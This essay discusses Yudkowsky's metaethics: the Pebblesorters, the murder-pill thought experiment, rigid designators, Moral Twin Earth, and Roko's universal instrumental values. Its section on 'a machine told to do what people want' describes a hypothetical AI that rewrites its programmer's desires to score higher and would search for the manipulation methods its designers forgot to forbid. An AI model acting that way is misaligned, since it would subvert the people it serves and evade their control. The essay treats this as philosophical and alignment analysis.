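Yudkowsky then makes a point about values, which he says works "sort-of similarly, but not exactly analogously". Suppose someone shows the Pebblesorters Adleman's test for whether a number is prime, and they recognise with great relief what they wanted all along. Their values are now reflectively coherent, but Yudkowsky says they still do not disagree with humans about what is right. A human who kicks over a heap of 3 pebbles is not claiming that 3 is composite. Likewise, a Pebblesorter who lets a child drown while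 he finishes a heap need not have any view about whether the death is bad.

Pebblesorters and humans respond to arguments about different things. Pebblesorters respond to rows of pebbles, while humans respond to the thought that hatred leads people to hurt themselves in order to hurt others more, or that nobody can deter serious harm without being willing to retaliate at a loss. Yudkowsky expects anyone who compares these arguments to conclude that Pebblesorters are talking about primes and humans are talking about what is right.

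Some readers had trouble with the word "license" in Yudkowsky's title. In *Seq Rerun No License To Be Human*, a discussion from 2012, one reader explained it as a kind of credential, so the title means that an act isn't moral just because it is human. The label "h-right" suggests the opposite. Under that label, the answer to why the child on the tracks should live would be "because that is what humans prefer", which doesn't mention the child. Yudkowsky writes, "I am not trying to do what's human," and would rather answer with things such as lives saved, happiness and control over one's own life.

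The Pebblesorters are not trying to do what is Pebblesorterish either. If they were trying to make the sort of heaps that Pebblesorters make, any heap they made would count as a success, including Biko's heap of 91 pebbles, and they would have had no reason to scatter it.

Yudkowsky says that humans have received a moral gift because they started out caring about things like happiness and friendship. People often suppose that these things are valuable because humans care about them, but he says it is "just the other way around". Suppose that humans gradually lost all interest in one another while some species of crow became capable of deep friendship. On Yudkowsky's view, the crows would now have the gift. If being human made things valuable, the humans' indifference would be valuable and the crows' friendship would not.

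The values that Yudkowsky calls a gift came from natural selection, a brutal process that happened to produce creatures that want to help each other. A purely causal account can describe this without calling it wonderful, and it looks wonderful only to someone who already judges by moral standards. One commenter made the point by rewriting the passage from the viewpoint of creatures that value prime heaps, with a "p-moral gift" that humans lack and a "great p-wonder" that some brains want prime heaps. Yudkowsky could accept every sentence of the parody if "p-wonder" means something splendid for producing prime heaps. But the parody shows that calling our values a gift is no evidence for them, because any creature could be just as grateful for its own values.

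Readers of the later post *Mirrors and Paintings* complained that Yudkowsky was drawing the target around where the arrow had landed. He replied that he had said so himself. He had used "moral miracle" to mean only that one arrives somewhere and then declares it the destination.

### A pill that makes everyone approve of murder

Ben Jones, a commenter on *No License To Be Human*, imagined half the population, and then everyone, taking a pill that makes them sincerely believe murder is right. If murder would still be wrong, he wanted to see the proof.

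Somebody might follow one of three rules: do what people want now, do what they will want later, or do what is right. Suppose the pill also makes people want to commit murder.

| Situation | What people want now | What they will want later | What is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has taken the pill. Should someone put it in the water supply? | No | Yes, if the new wants are easier to satisfy | No |
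| Everyone took the pill last week. May people commit murder? | Yes | Yes, unless it wears off | No |
| There is no pill, but most people want to keep slavery. Should it continue? | Yes | Only if they will go on wanting it | No |

The first and third rules give the same answer about the water supply, which may be why people confuse them. They give different answers once people have taken the pill, and also about slavery, where people can want the wrong thing without a pill.

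One commenter described Yudkowsky's "right" as generalised from the sense of rightness that every human has. Another replied that this could only mean the sense humans have "right now", since people in the past may have had a different one and people after the pill certainly would. The third rule still differs from the first rule fixed at one date, though this reply makes them sound alike. The date only sets the starting point for Yudkowsky's test, which includes arguments that people have not yet heard, so slavery can fail the test even in a society that approves of it.

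Whether Jones can have his proof depends on how the pill works. It might leave the pill-takers' moral test unchanged and only impair their judgment, as if Biko had been drunk when he counted his 91 pebbles. In that case they are mistaken by their own standard, and a good enough argument could show them that. Or the pill might replace the test. Then the pill-takers use the word "right" for something new and resemble the Pebblesorters, and arguments about the victims may not affect them. Murder is wrong in both cases, but the pill-takers would have a reason to accept a proof of this only in the first.

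Another reader tried to give people who had taken the pill a reason not to murder. They all want to kill, but none of them wants to be killed, so a world of constant murder would be bad even for the murderers. This is sensible advice for people on the pill, but as an account of why murder is wrong, it depends on the murderer's fear for his own life, which a second pill could remove.

### A machine told to do what people want

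The difference between the rules matters in practice if someone builds a machine that can change what people want. *Morality as Fixed Computation* replies to the philosopher Toby Ord, who had suggested summarizing Yudkowsky's view as "I should X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary because, after the pill, he might well attempt murder even if he were fully informed, and the summary would then imply that he should.

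Yudkowsky explains the problem with telling an AI, "Do what I want." Suppose its programmer weakly desires X. The AI gives 20 points to a world where he still has that desire and there are 20 units of X, and 60 points to a world where he strongly desires Y and there are 30 units of Y. It gives 0 points if what he wants does not match what exists. If X is hard to get, the AI's best plan is to make the programmer crave Y and then produce a great deal of it. Yudkowsky suggests that Y might be iron atoms, which are very stable. The AI would then destroy the world while giving the programmer exactly what he wants.

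Yudkowsky considers three repairs and thinks they all fail:

- The designers could put a ceiling on the score. But if the ceiling is 20 and the AI has a 90% chance of obtaining enough X, the expected score is 18, and it can get closer to 20 by making the programmer want something almost certain to be available.
- They could forbid the AI to change the programmer. Then it could not talk to him, because talking to people changes them.
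- They could forbid particular ways of changing him. Then a very intelligent machine would have a motive to look for the ways they had forgotten.

A reader of *Mirrors and Paintings* proposed a better repair, which was to count only the minds that exist when the AI makes its decision. The AI would still care about the future, but only as much as those minds did, so it would no longer have a motive to drug everybody tomorrow. The reader worried that this repair would fail if time travel were easy. Even without time travel, tomorrow's decisions would depend on tomorrow's minds, so if someone else handed out the pills overnight, the AI would be helping murderers the next day.

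*Mirrors and Paintings*, published three days after *No License To Be Human*, describes what Yudkowsky would do instead. Since the programmers cannot write out the moral test, the AI must find it by studying human brains. But they must not tell it that whatever humans desire is right, since this would again give it a reason to alter their brains. In his metaphor, if humans are like PA, the AI should be like PA+1, not Self-PA. It should resemble the third calculator, which examines the first one's transistors to find out which sum it is doing, and that sum stays the same even if somebody later tampers with the first calculator.

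The plan behind this dates from four years earlier, when Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were.

Several readers doubted that this has a single answer. Someone who hears argument A and then argument B may end up with different values than if she had heard B first. If so, the phrase "the arguments that would change her mind" does not define a single test. One reader replied that any effect of order would be an error to correct, like the effect of a pill. But correcting it requires knowing which order is right, or having some other way to choose between the results. Yudkowsky answered that he had never promised a single outcome, and that where the results diverge, the AI should keep several options open instead of choosing among them.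 This seems wise as an instruction to a machine, but it also means that "right" may have no fixed answer in the cases where people most want one.

### What could check a moral starting point?

Soon after *No License To Be Human* appeared, a reader asked whether the two gifts were of the same kind. Perhaps "good reasoning" is also just a name for our own habits, or perhaps the Anti-Inductors are making a kind of mistake that the Pebblesorters are not.

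The second answer looks right. Another commenter imagined large groups of inductors and Anti-Inductors in a partly hostile environment, and expected the inductors to last much longer. A reader called Yvain kept induction because he suspected that it reflects how the universe really works, though he could not prove this without using it. The experiment doesn't give a neutral proof either, since the survivors need induction to conclude that their habits will keep working. But the environment still affects who survives, whether or not anyone accepts the proof. Bread has always nourished people and hemlock has always killed them, so an Anti-Inductor will expect the opposite, eat the hemlock and die, however coherent his reasons.

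Nothing like this happens to the Pebblesorters, who can predict events well and may live long lives building prime heaps. Even if they died out, this would not show that their values were wrong, because a cruel species might outlast a kind one.

A commenter on *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*, another post in the series, made a similar point using arithmetic. He could check his multiplication of 19 and 103 by laying out 103 rows of 19 pebbles and counting them, but when he worked out what was moral, he had only the calculator itself to examine. A participant in the 2012 discussion said that science has a "physical truth oracle", meaning that claims can be tested by observation, and that morality has none. He also doubted that he would accept a moral test if someone found one. If it went against his present judgment, he would probably decide the test was faulty, as he would with a calculator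 that kept giving 2 + 2 = 5.

The question of how anyone could show a moral statement to be false also came up in *Seq Rerun You Provably Can't Trust Yourself*. A partial method came from the other thread. It uses the statements "in this situation it is immoral to do any of these things" and "in this situation it is immoral to do none of them". If people can always avoid acting immorally, at least one of these is false, so any moral system that implies both must be mistaken. The method works without agreement about which acts are wrong. But it only detects a kind of incoherence, and Yudkowsky has just argued in a whole post that coherence is not enough.

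Yudkowsky's analogy is weakest here because Inductors and Anti-Inductors give different answers to the same question, whereas humans and Pebblesorters, by his own account, are asking different questions. Inductors and Anti-Inductors disagree about whether the sun will rise, and in the morning one of them turns out to be wrong. So he cannot tell the Pebblesorters that they are wrong and he is right, as he tells the Anti-Inductors. He can tell them that what they are doing is not right, but they could agree and still keep sorting pebbles.

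## Whether the theory is relativism after all

Yvain, commenting on *No License To Be Human*, compared Yudkowsky to an umpire. When people accuse this umpire of favouring one team, he answers that he ignores the teams and only follows the rulebook. He does follow it, but he wrote it to favour that team. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody designed human values, and much of what humans do is wrong by those values. But it does show that Yudkowsky has to defend the rules themselves, because showing that every call follows from them doesn't explain why anyone should play by them.

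Roko complained that Yudkowsky had made "right" constant by decree, as one might define the speed of light. Physicists have in fact done this. Since 1983 a metre has been the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so no experiment could give light a different speed in metres per second. Roko thought that "humans are better than Pebblesorters" was empty in the same way, because Yudkowsky had defined "good" as whatever humans go for. Yudkowsky replied that he defines it by such things as sentient beings living, people being happy and minds exploring new territory. Humans are not on that list, so it is a further question whether they promote what is on it. (Defining the metre doesn't settle the height of the Eiffel Tower either.)

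This reply shows that the claim isn't empty, but it doesn't answer Yvain, because a Pebblesorter could defend prime heaps in exactly the same way. The commenter who put "p-" in front of the moral words had noticed this.

### Different questions

Yudkowsky's main answer, that humans and Pebblesorters are asking different questions, comes from *The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?*, a post from earlier that August. Suppose a Pebblesorter splits a heap of 38 pebbles into two heaps of 19. The Pebblesorter and a human can agree that the new heaps are prime and that the split saves nobody's life. Once they have told each other everything they know, they may not disagree about any statement.

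He says the same about natural selection, which left dying gazelles in pain even when the pain was no longer useful. He would not call this a disagreement with humans about mercy, because natural selection has no beliefs.

He also denies that human morality is arbitrary. He calls something arbitrary if one would expect a justification for it and find none, whereas people can say why a child should live. He grants that human morality is "p-arbitrary", meaning that nobody can justify it by appeal to primes, but he doesn't think this matters. Roko called the theory "unashamedly unjustified", and Yudkowsky answered that it was "unabashedly justified", by moral arguments. Both descriptions are partly right. Roko wanted a reason that did not already presuppose some morality, and Yudkowsky thinks that nobody has one.

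Roko then imagined humans and Pebblesorters at war over the galaxy. A mediator could hardly end the war by telling each side that it was already obeying its own kind of "ought", and most people would say that the two sides disagree about what is right. Yudkowsky replied that game theory routinely deals with agents who have different goals, and calls their conflicts games or problems. Decades earlier, the philosopher Charles Stevenson had drawn a similar distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. Two friends who want to eat at different restaurants may agree about the food, prices and music at both. Yudkowsky can easily describe the war as a disagreement in attitude. It is harder to believe that an abolitionist and a slaveholder disagree only in attitude, and he needs them to be answering the same question if one of them is to be mistaken.

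### What "right" picks out

A rigid designator is a term that picks out the same thing in every possible situation, however its reference was first fixed. Suppose an astronomer counts the eight planets in our solar system and names that number "Octo". She uses the planets only to show which number she means. If a ninth planet had formed, the number of planets would have been odd, but the number we actually call Octo would still have been 8, and therefore even.

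Now suppose that an astronomer in a system with nine planets introduces the word "Octo" in the same way. In her language, "Octo is even" is false. She is talking about 9, so she has made no mistake about 8.

Yudkowsky's "right" works like "Octo", except that the speaker's mind, rather than the planets, fixes what the word refers to. If everyone came to approve of murder, murder would still be wrong, just as Octo would still be even if the number of planets changed. But speakers with very different minds would have used "right" for something else. Yudkowsky is therefore a relativist if relativism means that what "right" refers to depends on who is speaking, but not if it means that what is right varies with the person, culture or species that judges. Much of the disagreement in the comments comes from using "relativism" for both views.

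In a later exchange, Yudkowsky said it is a physical fact about him that he finds certain moral arguments compelling, but that this fact is not what compels him. A commenter granted in reply that "right" was a rigid designator, but still accused him of chauvinism. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky had singled out one of countless possible computations because human brains happen to run it.

Someone in the same discussion also pointed out that one has to interview humans to learn which computation "right" refers to. This is true of every word. One has to ask people who use the word "prime" to learn what it means, but nobody concludes that the primality of 19 depends on mathematicians. Yudkowsky's 2012 post *By Which It May Be Judged* again compares rightness to arithmetic. If there are 2 apples and 3 apples on a table, their product is 6, although grinding up the table (or the universe)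 would not turn up a 6 anywhere. But this doesn't make rightness special, since every other computation, including the Pebblesorters', also has answers.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment that tests this kind of theory. They adapted it from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, abbreviated XYZ. When people there say "water", they are talking about XYZ, not making a mistake about H₂O, and a visitor from Earth who found this out would stop arguing with them.

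On Moral Twin Earth, people also use the words "right" and "wrong" to judge acts, assign blame and decide what to do. But they feel guilt slightly more readily than we do and sympathy slightly less, so their use of "right" follows rules about duties, while ours (in the story) follows the consequences of acts. Suppose a visitor from Earth says it is right for a surgeon to kill one patient to save five, and the locals say it isn't. If moral words worked like "water", both would be correct and the argument would be a misunderstanding. Horgan and Timmons think this is plainly wrong, because the visitor and the locals disagree about what is right.

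Horgan and Timmons aimed the case at realists who identified moral properties with natural ones, but it also applies to Yudkowsky. He could reply that the two populations are similar enough to share one computation, so further argument would show that one side is mistaken. But Horgan and Timmons can stipulate that no argument would ever make the two populations agree, and then he has to say that they mean different things by their moral words and don't actually disagree.

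Pebblesorters are an easy case for Yudkowsky because hardly anyone hears "correct heap" as a moral phrase. His story "Three Worlds Collide" contains a harder one. Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, recalls the story's aliens, who eat their own sentient, suffering children. They endorse this on reflection, and kept doing it after they gained the power to change. The human word "good" translates into their language as "to eat children". Yudkowsky can say that what these aliens do is horribly wrong and that humans should stop them if they can, but he can't say that they are mistaken about what is right. Many readers want to say exactly that, although it is hard to see what more it would accomplish if no argument could persuade the aliens.

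Janice Dowell questioned the test in "The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth" (2016). She argued that competent speakers of English have no special authority about what words mean in a language they don't speak, even if it sounds like English. If she is right, the feeling that the visitor and the locals disagree is weak evidence, because it may only reflect our habit of translating their word as "right".

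### Whether all humans share one computation

The problem raised by the imaginary aliens might also arise between people. Yudkowsky thinks that a future would lose nearly all its value if people spent eternity replaying a single perfect experience, or lived in machines that gave them pleasant experiences but no contact with reality. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith reports that some of his friends endorse values that would allow these things. Either the friends are misjudging a test that they share with Yudkowsky, or they have a different test. If their test is different, "living in an experience machine is bad" could be true when Yudkowsky says it and false when they do.

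The hope that reflection would bring them together rests on what Carlsmith calls "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He borrows an illustration from Scott Alexander (Yvain). The San Francisco Bay Area's red and green train lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger travelling between those stations can take either. After that, one goes to Richmond and the other to Warm Springs. Moral systems likewise agree that stealing from the poor is bad, because people developed them to fit familiar cases, but they diverge when pushed to extremes. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on a great deal with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer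 it empty.

In his warnings about artificial intelligence, Yudkowsky argues that if a very powerful mind pursues slightly wrong values, the result will be nearly worthless. Carlsmith points out that the argument isn't restricted to machines, so it seems to imply that most humans, given such power, would also produce a nearly worthless future by one another's values. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks that a great many people would make a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would. Selfishness is another difficulty, because if Bob's deepest values are about what happens to Bob, and Sally's are about what happens to Sally, they have different tests however similar their brains are.

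A reader of *Invisible Frameworks* posed a dilemma for Yudkowsky's plan to have an AI extrapolate what humanity as a whole would want. If all humans share any right goal that one of them has, the AI could extrapolate from any one person and wouldn't need to consult billions. If they don't, the AI may discard a right goal because too many people oppose it. Another reader answered that the AI would not discard goals merely because few people share them. If one person wants a candy bar and nobody minds, he gets it. But this answer doesn't address cases where a right goal conflicts with a more popular wrong one. There are good practical reasons for consulting everyone, such as the chance that any single person is badly mistaken or selfish, but these are reasons for compromise and don't show that there is a single human test.

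Moral argument still has a point, because people can correct one another where their moral standards overlap. The debate over slavery may well have been such a case, since defenders of slavery often relied on false claims about the slaves. But neither party to an argument can tell from their own perspective how far their standards overlap.

### Universal instrumental values

Roko hoped to avoid this by choosing values that favour no species. Whatever an agent's final goals are, it will probably find energy, knowledge and the ability to travel useful. Roko called these universal instrumental values, or UIVs, and proposed that people adopt them as terminal values. One commenter thought they were the same as Steve Omohundro's "basic AI drives", which include protecting oneself and acquiring resources. Roko preferred UIVs to the philosopher William Frankena's list, which included life, health,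 pleasure, truth and wisdom, because such a list seemed to him relative to the beings who drew it up.

*Invisible Frameworks* begins with the word "universal". Whatever a green button does, some possible mind has the single goal of not pressing green buttons, so there is no button that every possible mind would press. To claim a large majority instead, Roko would first have to decide how much weight each kind of mind gets, because there are infinitely many possible minds, and nothing about the minds themselves determines those weights.

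Yudkowsky then considers what living by these values would be like. People drive to get chocolate or go to dinner parties, and nearly every agent needs to travel. Someone who therefore made travel a terminal value would drive around with no destination. If a dinner is worth 10 points and the drive matters only because it leads there, the whole evening is worth 10. Giving the drive another 3 points of its own counts the same benefit twice, and the driver will set out even when there is no dinner.

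People do come to enjoy means for their own sake, and one reader remarked that driving is fun until it gets boring. But they enjoy driving because it appeals to them, and would enjoy it just as much if no other agent drove. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko was also relying on what appealed to him, since Roko had proposed "creativity" as a UIV and would presumably reject "drive a car". Marcello suggested a harsher UIV, destroying every agent with different goals, because this would help achieve most goals. Another commenter objected that this usually takes too many resources to be worth it. Even if so, Roko's ethics would permit extermination once it took few enough resources.

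A participant in *Seq Rerun Invisible Frameworks*, a 2012 discussion, denied that most agents share any instrumental choice. His example was a happiness maximiser and a happiness minimiser. The maximiser will press a button that gives his own future self free energy, because he will use it to make people happy. But the minimiser will refuse to press a button that gives *the maximiser's* future self free energy.

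Another participant replied with an example involving two switches. Someone decides now whether to flip switch A, and someone controls switch B later. The numbers are the amounts of happiness that result if whoever controls B makes the best choice by his own lights:

| Who controls switch B later | A left alone | A flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The maximiser | +1 | +3 |
| The minimiser | −1 | −3 |

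Flipping A increases the power of whoever controls B. If each agent will control B himself, both will flip A, because the maximiser then gets +3 instead of +1 and the minimiser gets −3 instead of −1. This is the kind of agreement that impressed Roko. But if the maximiser is going to control B whatever happens, the minimiser won't flip A.

So both agents want "more power for me", but "me" refers to a different agent each time. Roko wanted a standard that did not depend on who was judging, and this one still does. He could drop the "me" and value power for everyone, but neither the maximiser nor the minimiser wants that, even as a means.

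A commenter named Carl had made much the same objection on Roko's blog, with the example of one agent who wants more suffering than pleasure and another who wants the reverse. Roko clarified that he had meant a very large set of agents "each considered in isolation". This clarification makes the claim of agreement more plausible, but morality is largely about how to treat others, and the agreement disappears once the agents have to deal with each other.

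The rest of the post is about what moved Roko. How many agents pursue something as a means is an objective question once someone has fixed the weights and categories, and so is how much health there is in a region. To get from "most agents seek X" to "I should value X for itself", Roko had to care about universality already. A paperclip maximizer would learn the same fact without changing its goals. Yudkowsky thinks Roko saw the Pebblesorters' starting point easily because it differed from his own, and overlooked his own because he was using it. Any decision to change one's values relies on values one already has. If Roko may rely on the human liking for universal rules, Yudkowsky sees no reason why he shouldn't also rely on the human liking for health and happiness.

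Roko first replied that Yudkowsky was assuming an absurd definition, under which a theory is objectively right only if every possible machine would accept it. No theory could pass that test, since one could build a machine that always outputs "I disagree". Another reader said that a universal morality should apply even to doorknobs, but need not convince them. Both points are fair against anyone who thinks objectivity requires universal persuasion, but Yudkowsky was arguing only that Roko's preference for universal values was itself a preference. Roko later agreed that the criticism was "largely correct", and that one could in principle reject any such preference. He had also explained that he was trying to formalise the philosophy of transhumanism, and never meant UIVs as goals for an AI.

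### Realists and the problem of caring

Roko gave up the view that reality favours some values over others, but others still hold it. A participant in *Seq Rerun The Bedrock of Morality* argued that human morality approximates objective truths about well-being and cooperation, as human counting approximates truths about numbers. Someone who watches sheep go by and recites "One, two, seventeen, six" is not counting, and on this view a creature that cares most about prime heaps is not doing morality. This fits how people use the word "morality" better than Yudkowsky's account of the child-eating aliens does. But a Pebblesorter could know every theorem about how agents can cooperate, use them all to organise larger teams of pebble-sorters, and still want prime heaps.

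*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an essay posted in June 2025, makes the bolder claim that any superintelligence would recognise objective value and therefore preserve humanity. One of its examples is the hexagonal grid, which encloses a given area with less wall than a grid of squares or triangles. (The saving over squares is about 7%, not the essay's 15%.) One reader agreed that a superintelligence could discern elegance, but denied that elegance makes anything inherently valuable. The reader is right, because a Pebblesorter short of building materials would also choose hexagonal storerooms, and would still fill them with pebbles. The essay repeats Roko's mistake of treating something useful for many purposes as if it were a purpose.

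Derek Parfit's realism is harder to dismiss, because he never claimed that intelligence guarantees good values. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preferences are consistent, and he may have no false beliefs about ordinary facts. Parfit thinks the man is still making a mistake, because the awfulness of agony gives him a reason to avoid it whether or not he cares. In *On What Matters*, Parfit argues that there are truths about reasons that are not truths about anyone's psychology. Yudkowsky could agree that the man shouldn't make this terrible choice, but he would explain this by appealing to the question that "should" refers to. Parfit would object that this explanation leaves out the reason's authority over the man himself.

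Shamik Dasgupta challenges realists to explain that authority. In "Normative Non-Naturalism and the Problem of Authority" (2017), he considers the view that goodness is a property distinct from all natural ones. He argues that even if such a property exists, realists must still explain why anyone should promote it instead of some other property, and that calling it "goodness" doesn't explain this. Dasgupta holds that all ethical concepts are on a par, so nothing in reality makes ours the ones to live by.

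Yudkowsky can accept that human and Pebblesorter values are on a par if this means only that physics and logic don't rank "right" above "p-right". He would deny that the two are equally good, since "good" is a human word and prime heaps have little value by its standard. His critics find this unfair, because he uses a human concept to decide whether human concepts are better. But someone who thinks that parity should make us less committed to saving the child also needs a standard by which parity matters. That standard would not come from the Pebblesorters, who have never worried about being fair to other species' values.
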